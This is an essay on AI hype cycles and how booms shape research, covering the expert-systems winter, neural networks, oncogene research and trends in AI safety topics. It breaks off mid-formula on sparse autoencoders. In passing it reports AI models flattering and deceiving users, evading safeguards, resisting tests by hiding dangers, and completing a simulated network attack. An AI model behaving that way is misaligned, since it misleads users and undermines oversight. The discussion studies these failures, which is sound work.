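A warning about Japanese competition brought public money into AI. In 1982 Japan had begun a programme to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded three companies in the field, campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for something like a space shuttle programme for knowledge systems. In 1983 DARPA launched a Strategic Computing Initiative, which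 it sold to Congress with promises of military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own.

Some of the people who benefited from the boom saw the danger. At the American AI society's annual meeting in 1984, when anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find a well-paid job, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" about how high expectations had become. He described a worst case that he thought unlikely, in which five years later the self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, every start-up had closed and sponsors had turned against the whole field. "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else," he added. He said some people called this possibility the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

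Much of what he predicted happened, roughly when he expected. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing money to high-performance numerical machines. Companies that had bought expert systems found that the software, which was meant to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other firms could afford that, particularly as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. Start-ups failed and investors stopped backing new ones.

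Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They also began as a bold idea of uncertain practicality, and researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, did most to turn it into working systems. They won their inventors prizes and reached the market at about the same time, through start-ups that included Oracle. But relational databases became standard in almost every company. An investor in 1984 could not have judged from early excitement alone which of the two would last, because the difference was how much it cost ordinary customers to keep using the product.

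Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Attendance thus took about 25 years to return to its peak, while Gartner gives three to five years for its whole curve. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

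Conference attendance also doesn't show what people were working on. The conferences filled up again in the 2010s because of neural networks, which have little in common with expert systems. A chart of AI as a whole would show a peak, a trough and a recovery, much like Fenn's curve, while a chart of expert systems would show only a peak and a fall, though their useful parts stayed in use under other names. So whether AI followed the hype cycle depends on whether it counts as one technology or several, and the model has no rule for deciding.

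### What survived, and who paid for it

The collapse hit start-ups and corporate AI groups first and hardest. Universities changed more slowly, and Haigh has found no sign that they dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. People who were still hoping for permanent jobs often could not wait for the field to recover, as established professors could.

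Many projects survived the AI winter by avoiding the name "artificial intelligence." Companies kept automating decisions with coded rules, but in the 1990s they called it business logic, and the same methods became central to network security. Researchers in what is now the most successful branch of AI called their work pattern recognition or machine learning, partly because the winter had made "artificial intelligence" an embarrassing label.

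Others had a sponsor with a practical problem who cared little whether the solution counted as AI. IBM began research on speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its mainframe computers. Fred Jelinek's group there gave up trying to write down the rules of language and instead had a computer work out from huge quantities of text which word was likely to follow which. The system used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Suitable text was scarce before the web, and the best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably recognise words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. By about 1992, in the middle of the AI winter, similar methods had become standard in language research.

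The history of neural networks is longer and does not match AI's usual summers and winters. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the network's outputs. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used American military funding to build a machine called the Perceptron, which had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that a network with a single layer of weights could learn only a limited range of patterns. For instance, it cannot learn to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

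Adding more layers removes that limit but makes it hard to tell which of thousands of weights deep in the network caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called backpropagation. It measures the error at the output, then works backwards layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed and adjusting it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

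Neural networks were out of fashion during the 1970s and early 1980s, while interest in AI was growing. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences because "none of them have met with any degree of success". Interest in them revived in the late 1980s, as expert systems were failing, then faded until the 2010s. Hype about AI in the early 1980s helped keep money from the approach that eventually worked, since people who were sure that intelligence was a matter of rules had little reason to fund anything else. Haigh suggests that losing faith in the dominant approach made AI more varied and more interesting. In the lean years, Judea Pearl developed methods for reasoning with probabilities, and other researchers built robots that reacted to their surroundings without planning every step.

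The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was the best-known patron of neural networks in those years. It appointed Hinton a fellow in 1987, when he moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Toronto. CIFAR quotes him as saying that the fellowship was part of the reason he came. Haigh gives another reason, which is that Hinton opposed American computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's missile defence programme. Hinton also had grants from Canada's national research council for science and engineering. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

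The CIFAR programme's stated aim was to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use that knowledge to build machines that learn in similar ways. CIFAR did not ask the group for a product. The programme brought together people from different universities and countries, including Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school for 28 students, and the school has since trained more than 2,700.

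In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a competition to recognise objects in photographs. Their neural network, AlexNet, easily beat every rival, including programs that specialists had refined for years. The current boom in AI grew out of that result.

CIFAR has an interest in telling this story, which probably overstates the institute's part. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, paid for some of the most important work, training networks to read handwritten digits with data from the United States Postal Service. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, was also developing neural networks. AlexNet also needed cheap graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games, and a very large collection of labelled photographs. Without CIFAR,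 neural networks would probably still have come back, perhaps a few years later and somewhere other than Toronto.

The institute's support was nevertheless well suited to a lean period. It was patient, did not depend on the approach being popular, and paid for people to meet as well as for their separate projects. But this success is limited evidence for patient funding, because historians can name the unfashionable idea that won, while nobody keeps a list of those that failed after twenty years of patient support. Artificial life, an attempt in the 1990s to study evolution with self-copying computer programs, drew much enthusiasm and then faded as a discipline. A funder in 1995 could not easily have known that neural networks would succeed and artificial life would not.

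### Is another bust due?

The evidence does not support the argument, often made by people who expect an AI bust, that a trough must follow because expectations have soared. Most technologies don't follow the hype cycle curve, and those that do share no common timetable. AI's own history contains one clear bust, one disputed bust, and a recovery that took a quarter of a century and came through a different technology.

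A technology's stage on Gartner's hype cycle is a poor guide to how much money it makes. Gartner judged in 2025 that generative AI had entered the trough of disillusionment, yet the Singapore Consensus noted that revenues from the most advanced models were still multiplying. Both could be true because Gartner's clients are mostly companies trying to get a return on software they have bought, and many were disappointed while AI developers' sales grew quickly. An investor who read "trough" as a signal to leave AI would have misread it.

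A bust is still possible, and the end of the expert systems boom is better evidence for this than the hype cycle curve. That boom ended because customers found that the products cost too much to maintain, a government sponsor did not get the military machines it had been promised, and the small number of funders the field relied on lost patience at about the same time. Observers can watch for each of these problems today. AI now earns far more from customers than it did in the 1980s, when DEC's $40 million was a famous saving, and its products work far better. But a handful of companies pay for most of the data centres, and they are assuming that sales will keep growing very fast. Slower sales growth than they have planned for might be enough to cause a bust, even if AI keeps improving.

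Public attention is a poor guide to when that might happen. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed AI coverage in three leading American newspapers and found that it was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with speculative futures. The tone was warmer when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Anyone who measured AI hype by the method that Ruef and Markard used for fuel cells might conclude that there was little of it, although investors were committing trillions of dollars.

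Research also does not always rise and fall with public attention. Fuel-cell engineers kept working after newspaper coverage faded, and AI's membership grew in a decade that its leaders remembered as a disaster. Researchers can also lose funding while attention grows. In November 2022, AI safety groups lost one of their largest funders when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the same month that ChatGPT brought AI wide public attention.

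## What would count as distortion

A boom can move researchers between topics without doing harm, since some topics deserve more people than they have. Critics who say hype distorts research claim that it does harm. Thais, for instance, argues that inflated claims about AI artificially restrict research and reward some directions over others. The word "artificially" implies that researchers would otherwise have been better distributed, but critics rarely describe that distribution. Without such a description, whether people call the growth of interpretability distortion or progress can depend on whether they like the field, and no figures could settle the argument.

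Hype has distorted research if researchers divide their effort differently than they would under a stated standard, and hype caused the difference. Researchers also crowd into topics because their supervisors taught them nothing else, which may be wasteful but isn't caused by hype.

### Three standards

The most demanding standard is expected value, which weighs the good a piece of research would do by its chance of succeeding. Under this standard, researchers are well spread when none of them could do more expected good by switching topics. Many people in AI safety already argue in these terms, but they disagree about the forecasts the standard depends on. Someone who expects AI to outperform people at almost everything within three years will usually want more work on today's models than someone who expects it in thirty.

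Another standard is what researchers would choose if every topic paid the same and grants were equally easy to get. This is easier to check, because one can ask them. But researchers have biases too, such as a taste for elegant problems, and money sometimes corrects these by drawing people to useful but dull work.

A funder could also deliberately support approaches that rest on different assumptions, so that one mistake can't ruin them all. Nobody then has to know which approach is best, but somebody still has to decide which are plausible enough to include, which is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed.

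### The rush into cancer genes

The same events can count as distortion by one of these standards and not by another, as with American cancer research in the 1980s. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied this research through interviews and laboratory visits in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988). She defines a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem.

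The approach was the oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can change into genes that cause cancer. It came with new techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. By the early 1980s a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes, order genetic material by post and use machines that made short stretches of DNA automatically. Fujimura calls the theory and techniques a package, because newcomers could use the techniques to work on a gene and the theory to decide which gene to work on and why.

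The package supplied what Fujimura, in a 1987 paper, had called doable problems. A problem is doable if the available techniques can answer it, the laboratory has or can easily get the equipment and skills, and somebody such as a funder or journal wants the result. It doesn't have to be important. A new assistant professor needed early results to win a grant and a grant to keep the job, so a difficult question that might take five years was too risky. One graduate student had been studying the immune system but switched to an oncogene after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it."

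The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, recorded 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling of existing work, since the agency created the category only in 1983. Other work lost funding. Chemotherapy research at the National Cancer Institute had shrunk by about 30% in six years, though its director said the reasons were scientific. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were joining the oncogene bandwagon mainly because others had joined it.

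If money had been neutral, the student would probably have stayed in immunology, so by that standard his move was a distortion. By expected value it probably wasn't. Oncogenes let biologists ask questions that no earlier method could answer, and the theory later led to drugs such as imatinib, which turned one form of leukaemia into a manageable disease. (The evidence available at the time was thinner, however. In 1984 the journal *Science* still called it circumstantial, though it was accumulating fast.)

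Applying the diversity standard leads to yet another conclusion. Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York, the country's largest cancer centre, moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, and an outsider described it as marching "in lockstep". Decades later immunologists produced checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system against tumours, and won the 2018 Nobel Prize in medicine for the discovery behind them. A funder who wanted diversity would have protected more immunologists in 1984 without having to foresee these drugs. Enough immunologists carried on elsewhere that nobody can say how much the bandwagon delayed this work, if at all.

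### Working where the light is

AI safety researchers have their own package of small models that anyone can download, public tests of bad behaviour and well-known training recipes. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this kind of work has taken over the field for bad reasons. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) starts from the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers similarly choose easy problems over ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

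He explains this with two imaginary newcomers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on debate between models and gets some small results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see his results, so he stays. The field can fill up with people like Bob this way even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

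Wentworth adds that people who glimpse the hardest part of a problem and see no way to approach it will flinch and turn to an easier version, then find a reason why that version matters. He also thinks company leaders who want to race ahead will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinkers make racing look acceptable. Only this last mechanism depends on the boom. The others would operate in any field with short grants, although a boom probably strengthens them by bringing in many newcomers at once who all need quick results.

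A good defense of tractable empirical work is that it yields feedback. A researcher who trains and tests a model may learn within days that an idea is wrong, while a theorist can reason for years without noticing an early mistake. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, adds that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often using crude tricks, and expects the same of alignment.

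Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to Wentworth that language specialists had once wrongly dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation unrelated to real understanding. Several of the papers that now look most important, including the GPT-2 paper, attracted little academic interest at the time. So work that seems to avoid the real problem may be the way to solve it. Wentworth accepted that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He had already granted in the essay that the easy things might be the right ones to work on, and a later reviewer thought much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation.

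The strength of the feedback argument depends on what the feedback is about. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it, adjust the training and repeat, because the score measures roughly what they want. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it turns on people. They test substitutes, such as a weaker model or a set of questions about honesty, and must then judge how well the results apply to the system they fear. They can quickly correct mistakes about the substitute, but they get almost no feedback on that judgement. Tractable work is therefore a good choice where the danger already appears in some form in current models, and a much weaker one where it would appear only in models able to hide it.

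### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, gives a different reason to worry about popular problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so would probably not release a system, or allow its release, until the problem looked solved. They would overlook an illegible problem. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, gives examples such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while obeying strict safety rules, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

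Dai therefore argues that solving a legible problem may do harm. It removes a reason to delay release, so powerful systems arrive sooner and researchers have less time for illegible problems, which nobody in charge has noticed. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. On this view, even a well-run experiment on a real danger can have negative expected value.

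Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, had already answered a version of this argument. As Dai summarises his answer, researchers may need to solve legible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills for less legible ones. Learning to align current models could be a step towards aligning systems that people can't supervise.

Commenters disputed Dai's assumption that leaders would hold off on building a system while known dangers remained. One pointed out that in July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. OpenAI, however, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Leaders seem to fix faults that embarrass them, but that is a weaker commitment than waiting. If they won't wait, solving legible problems does less harm than Dai fears, but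 explaining obscure problems to them also does less good. The commenter who cited the Pentagon contract also suggested that legible problems might tend to be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would direct scarce researchers to the wrong problems.

### What an uneven split costs

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between two topics, and the value of the work on each topic grows with the square root of its staff, so four times as many people produce twice as much. This roughly represents the first arrivals taking the best ideas. If *n* people work on the crowded topic, and *a* and *b* measure how valuable the crowded and neglected topics are, the total value is *a*√*n* + *b*√(100 − *n*). It is highest when the numbers of people in the two topics are in the ratio *a*² to *b*².

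If the topics are equally valuable, an even split produces √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A 90/10 split produces √90 + √10, or about 12.6, a loss of 11%. If the neglected topic is twice as valuable, the best split is 20/80, which produces about 22.4. The 90/10 split then produces 15.8, a loss of 29%.

| Value of the crowded topic, relative to the neglected one | Best split | Loss from 90/10 | Loss from 50/50 |
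|---|---|---|---|
| Three times | 90/10 | 0% | 11% |
| Twice | 80/20 | 1% | 5% |
| Equal | 50/50 | 11% | 0% |
| Half | 20/80 | 29% | 5% |
| One third | 10/90 | 40% | 11% |

A 90/10 split is optimal if the crowded topic is three times as valuable, so publication counts alone can't show distortion. Misjudging the topic's value can do more harm with a 90/10 split, which loses up to 40% in the table, than with an even split, which never loses more than 11%. If the crowded topic is equally likely to be three times or one third as valuable, an even split is best. So when people are very unsure, maximizing expected value and diversifying lead to much the same split.

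"Value" here includes how much progress people can make. If the neglected topic matters twice as much but researchers there get half as far, the two topics are equally valuable and the best split is 50/50. The reply to Wentworth affects the calculation in this way. If Dai is right that some popular work does net harm, ideally no one would work on it.

The square root is an assumption, and a different curve could reverse the advice. If value rose in direct proportion to staff, an uneven split between equal topics would lose no value. If each person achieved more in a larger group, crowding would be an advantage. This may be true of some safety work, since interpretability researchers share tools that only a large group would bother to build.

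### When a rush is justified

New evidence can be a good reason for many people to change topic at once. Few safety researchers studied chatbots before 2020. A few years later hundreds of millions of people were using them, and researchers could observe real systems flattering and deceiving people and evading safeguards. Moving to language models made sense by expected value, even without the hype. A rush that follows evidence should slow down when the evidence weakens. By 1984, the biologists Fujimura studied were instead joining a rush because others had. In AI safety the two kinds of rush are hard to separate, because the striking results and the money tended to arrive together.

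Another defence is that overshooting can fund exploration. Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette developed this idea in studies of the Apollo programme and, with Ryan Woodard, the Human Genome Project (*Innovation as a social bubble*, 2011). In what they call a social bubble, enthusiasts encourage each other to commit far more than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, so society explores risky ideas that cautious investors would have refused. The genome project's promised medical benefits came much later than its promoters had suggested, but it gave all biologists a free reference sequence. Both projects succeeded, though, so they can't show how often such bubbles produce nothing useful.

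The toy model supports part of this defence. Suppose a field has 100 researchers split evenly between two equal topics, and a boom brings in 100 more who all choose the same one. The resulting 150/50 split is about 3% worse than the best use of 200 people, but 37% better than before the boom. A boom can therefore distort a field and still leave it better off, if it brings in new researchers and doesn't just pull existing ones off other work.

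### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do some safety research, and they do it best where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures with public tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to users' attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt used about half an hour of computing, and the agents saw the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

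Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise a method, together covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents could try again, which the people could not, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so being able to make many attempts is also a real advantage. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

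The agents also clustered around popular methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95% belonged to one family of techniques. Both approaches dominated the published literature. This didn't visibly hurt the agents' scores, and on two failures they switched techniques when another worked better. A funder who wanted diversity should still worry. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, so a hundred agreeing results could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

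AI models are poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Most models did little better than guessing. General ability didn't help much, since Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

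Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement by letting them talk, keeping only judgements they felt strongly about and dropping pairs with similar scores. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, anyone applying the expected-value standard has to rely on these judgements, and experts seem to share them mainly in the clearest cases.

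Outside safety, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of AI with the papers that human researchers later published. It found that the models identified a field's directions better than they devised concrete approaches. Because it scores proposals by how closely they match researchers' choices, a model trained to score well would learn a field's fads along with its good judgement.

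This probably makes measurable problems even more attractive, since a newcomer with a few agents can now get a publishable result on a known failure in days. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a test, and that failures which emerge only over days of work will take far longer to study. They suggest that people should choose or build the tests, leave the search for methods to agents, and then refine the best methods. Building a test for a danger nobody has yet measured is close to what Dai recommends, but it is slower and riskier for a career than supervising agents on a known one.

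In the toy model, suppose the two topics are equally valuable and agents add the work of 80 researchers to the measurable one. The best split of the 100 humans is then 10 on the measurable topic and 90 on the other. If 90 stayed on the measurable topic, the field would produce 28% more than before the agents arrived, but it would fall about 15% short of its best possible output, compared with 11% before.

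## Which safety topics grew during the boom

Since 2022, most of the growth in AI safety research has been in work on existing language models. Two datasets from 2026 can be used to track individual topics. A small team counted safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Separately, one researcher compiled a table of events in the field since 2005, along with yearly counts of preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Both datasets are better evidence that a topic grew than of why it grew.

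### Papers at the main conferences

The conference team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted between 2019 and the middle of 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities work, or a mixed class covering truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

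Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet met. The conferences more than quadrupled in size over the same years, but this accounts for little of the rise, since safety would have had only about 40 papers in 2026 at its 2019 share. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 101 papers to 370. *Whose Safety?*, which covers more papers, shows a similar jump that year and almost the same share for 2025 (6.4%, against 6.1% here).

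| Topic | Safety papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |
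| Seven others | 142 | 6% |

Adversarial robustness, which is about making models resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. The number of papers on dangerous capabilities and on deception by models grew from almost zero.

Paper counts are a poor measure of how much work is done on the topics at the bottom of the table. AI control has only nine papers, a third as many as agent foundations, but several well-funded groups work on it. They tend to publish in reports and blog posts, which the team did not count.

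The boundary of safety is also unclear, particularly for the largest topic. The language model had to classify papers on understanding neural networks as either safety or explainability from only their titles and abstracts. Roytburg and Miller (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442. They treat interpretability as a safety topic and transparency as an ethics topic, but acknowledge that both deal with the opacity of models.

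Some of the growth could be a change of vocabulary. Drew McDermott feared that researchers would rename their projects in a bust, and a boom gives them a similar incentive to adopt fashionable terms. Someone who wrote about "explainable AI" in 2019 might do much the same work in 2025 and mention alignment in the abstract. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Researchers could test it by removing the fashionable words from the abstracts, having the model classify the papers again, and seeing how much of the rise disappears. Relabelling could hardly explain a 25-fold rise in share, but it might explain a good part of interpretability's lead.

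### Who wrote the new papers

The conference team also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names on its list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and for 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose full text it could get. These figures are minimums, because the list is incomplete and the search could miss credits in an appendix. The 2019 share is also unreliable because it is based on only nine papers. Even so, about 800 safety papers in 2026 had no visible tie to the organisations that built the field.

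Either a bandwagon or mainstream researchers coming to take the subject seriously on its merits would produce this pattern. Knowing whether the newcomers stay would help distinguish the two. Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 authors across safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025, and only 4,564 of them, about 22%, had written more than one paper in the set. Many of the rest may be students who had just started, or specialists who helped with one project. A count in 2028 of how many of the 2024 and 2025 newcomers had published again on safety would be much more informative, especially compared with the same figure for another new topic in machine learning.

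### Topics that rose, merged or faded

The event table lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications, closures and the founding of organisations. It covers 129 people and organisations and 18 topics. The compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the number of events is a poor measure of how active the field was. The preprint counts are more useful. They come from keyword searches of arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their papers.

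Keyword searches can miscount papers. The word "interpretability" alone matched papers from all over machine learning, so the compiler searched instead for narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoder" and "probing". Some topics also overlap, so adding their counts together would count some papers twice. For the whole field, the compiler ran one combined search that counted each paper once.

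| Year | All safety preprints | Interpretability | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The compiler distinguishes topics that rose, topics that the wider industry absorbed, and topics that faded. Interpretability is the main example of a rise, but it grew about as fast as safety research in general. Its preprints multiplied by 9.5 from 2021 to 2025, reaching 657 in 2025, while all safety preprints multiplied by 10.9. Interpretability lagged until 2024, then grew faster than the rest in 2025. Most of its growth on arXiv could therefore reflect the general boom in safety research rather than special enthusiasm for the topic.

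Better evidence of dangerous capabilities probably explains most of the growth in evaluations. Before about 2022, no model could do enough damage to make testing for such capabilities interesting. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so the same month. As models gained such abilities, it was natural for researchers to start testing for them. But governments also created institutes to run these tests, so some of the growth would have happened even if the results had been less interesting. The two influences would be easier to tell apart if models stopped improving for a few years, because researchers following the evidence would move to other topics while institutes with fixed budgets would go on testing.

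The compiler uses learning from human feedback as an example of absorption. The number of preprints on it grew 71-fold in four years because companies adopted it for their products, and people stopped thinking of it as a safety topic.

Agent foundations and macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects and the largest risks to them, faded. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered agent foundations, moved from technical research to communications and policy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the centre of macrostrategy, closed the same year. The closure followed a long dispute with the university's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising, so the AI boom probably did not cause it.

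The evidence that agent foundations shrank is weaker than it looks. Hardly any papers used the name before 2024, so preprint counts cannot show a decline, and the setbacks in the table mainly concern one organisation. The number of people working on the topic may have stayed steady while the rest of the field grew tenfold, in which case the boom only made it look smaller by comparison. Asking everyone who worked on agent foundations in 2018 what they did next and why would answer the question, and the group is small enough to make that possible.

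### Thirty-seven times more attention than money

The compiler measures scientific attention by preprints and claims that interpretability receives 36.9 times as much as its funding would predict. The predicted number of preprints is the $1.04 million in grants recorded for interpretability multiplied by the average number of preprints per grant dollar across all topics.

The result depends almost entirely on the $1.04 million figure, which is far too low. It comes from a list of 79 individual grants worth $763.6 million, which leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have employed some of the largest interpretability teams in the world. A team of eight people paid $130,000 each, a modest salary for the industry, would cost $1.04 million a year.

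The compiler counted other money for interpretability in different categories. Some grants covered technical safety in general, and the compiler could not assign $83.6 million to any safety topic. Programmes that train young researchers counted as field-building, even if their students worked on interpretability. The compiler recorded the $50 million that investors put into the start-up Goodfire but reasonably left it out of the grant total, because investors expect a return.

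Adding that one investment to the grants raises interpretability's funding to about $51 million and lowers its ratio of actual to expected preprints from 37 to roughly 0.8. A ratio that depends so heavily on a single item can't support any conclusion about whether interpretability is underfunded.

### Learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early version of learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two attempts at a task a person will prefer. It gives each attempt a score, *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). If A scores one point higher, that probability is 73%. The developer adjusts the reward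 model until its predictions fit the choices people made, then uses its scores as the reward for training the main system.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback attracted little attention for several years. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to language models, and human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training.

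In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. A student with a downloaded model, a public set of comparisons and a few graphics processors could now run an experiment. The problem had become what Joan Fujimura calls "doable", and preprints rose from 275 in 2023 to 1,010 in 2024.

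Hype cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first succeeded, because it produced a large, measurable improvement before most people had heard of it. It also made chatbots much easier to use, so alignment research helped to start the boom. The later rush is harder to explain, because in 2023 the evidence, a cheaper alternative called direct preference optimisation and the excitement over ChatGPT arrived within months of one another. If the cheaper method mattered most, it should have drawn in mainly small university groups that could not afford RLHF. If money mattered most, growth should have been concentrated in companies and the laboratories they sponsor. The preprint counts don't record where authors work, but someone could add this from the papers.

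It is also unclear how much of this research still concerns safety. The conference team's language model classified only 457 papers from eight years as alignment training, while 1,777 preprints from 2025 alone mentioned human feedback or a related method. Most of those preprints were probably ordinary engineering to make models more useful. Safety and product work overlap just as closely inside companies. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also designs the persona of the company's assistant, Claude.

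A safety method that every developer uses is a success by most standards, because a method protects people only if developers use it. But once a method becomes routine, its users have more reason to improve its scores than to look for cases where it fails. Such failures can reach the public, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The sparse autoencoder wave

Interpretability also saw a rush of interest, and a clearer disappointment. A language model represents each fragment of text it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, a unit that produces one of these numbers, would represent one concept. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts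 than neurons represents those concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the packing. It turns an activation, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

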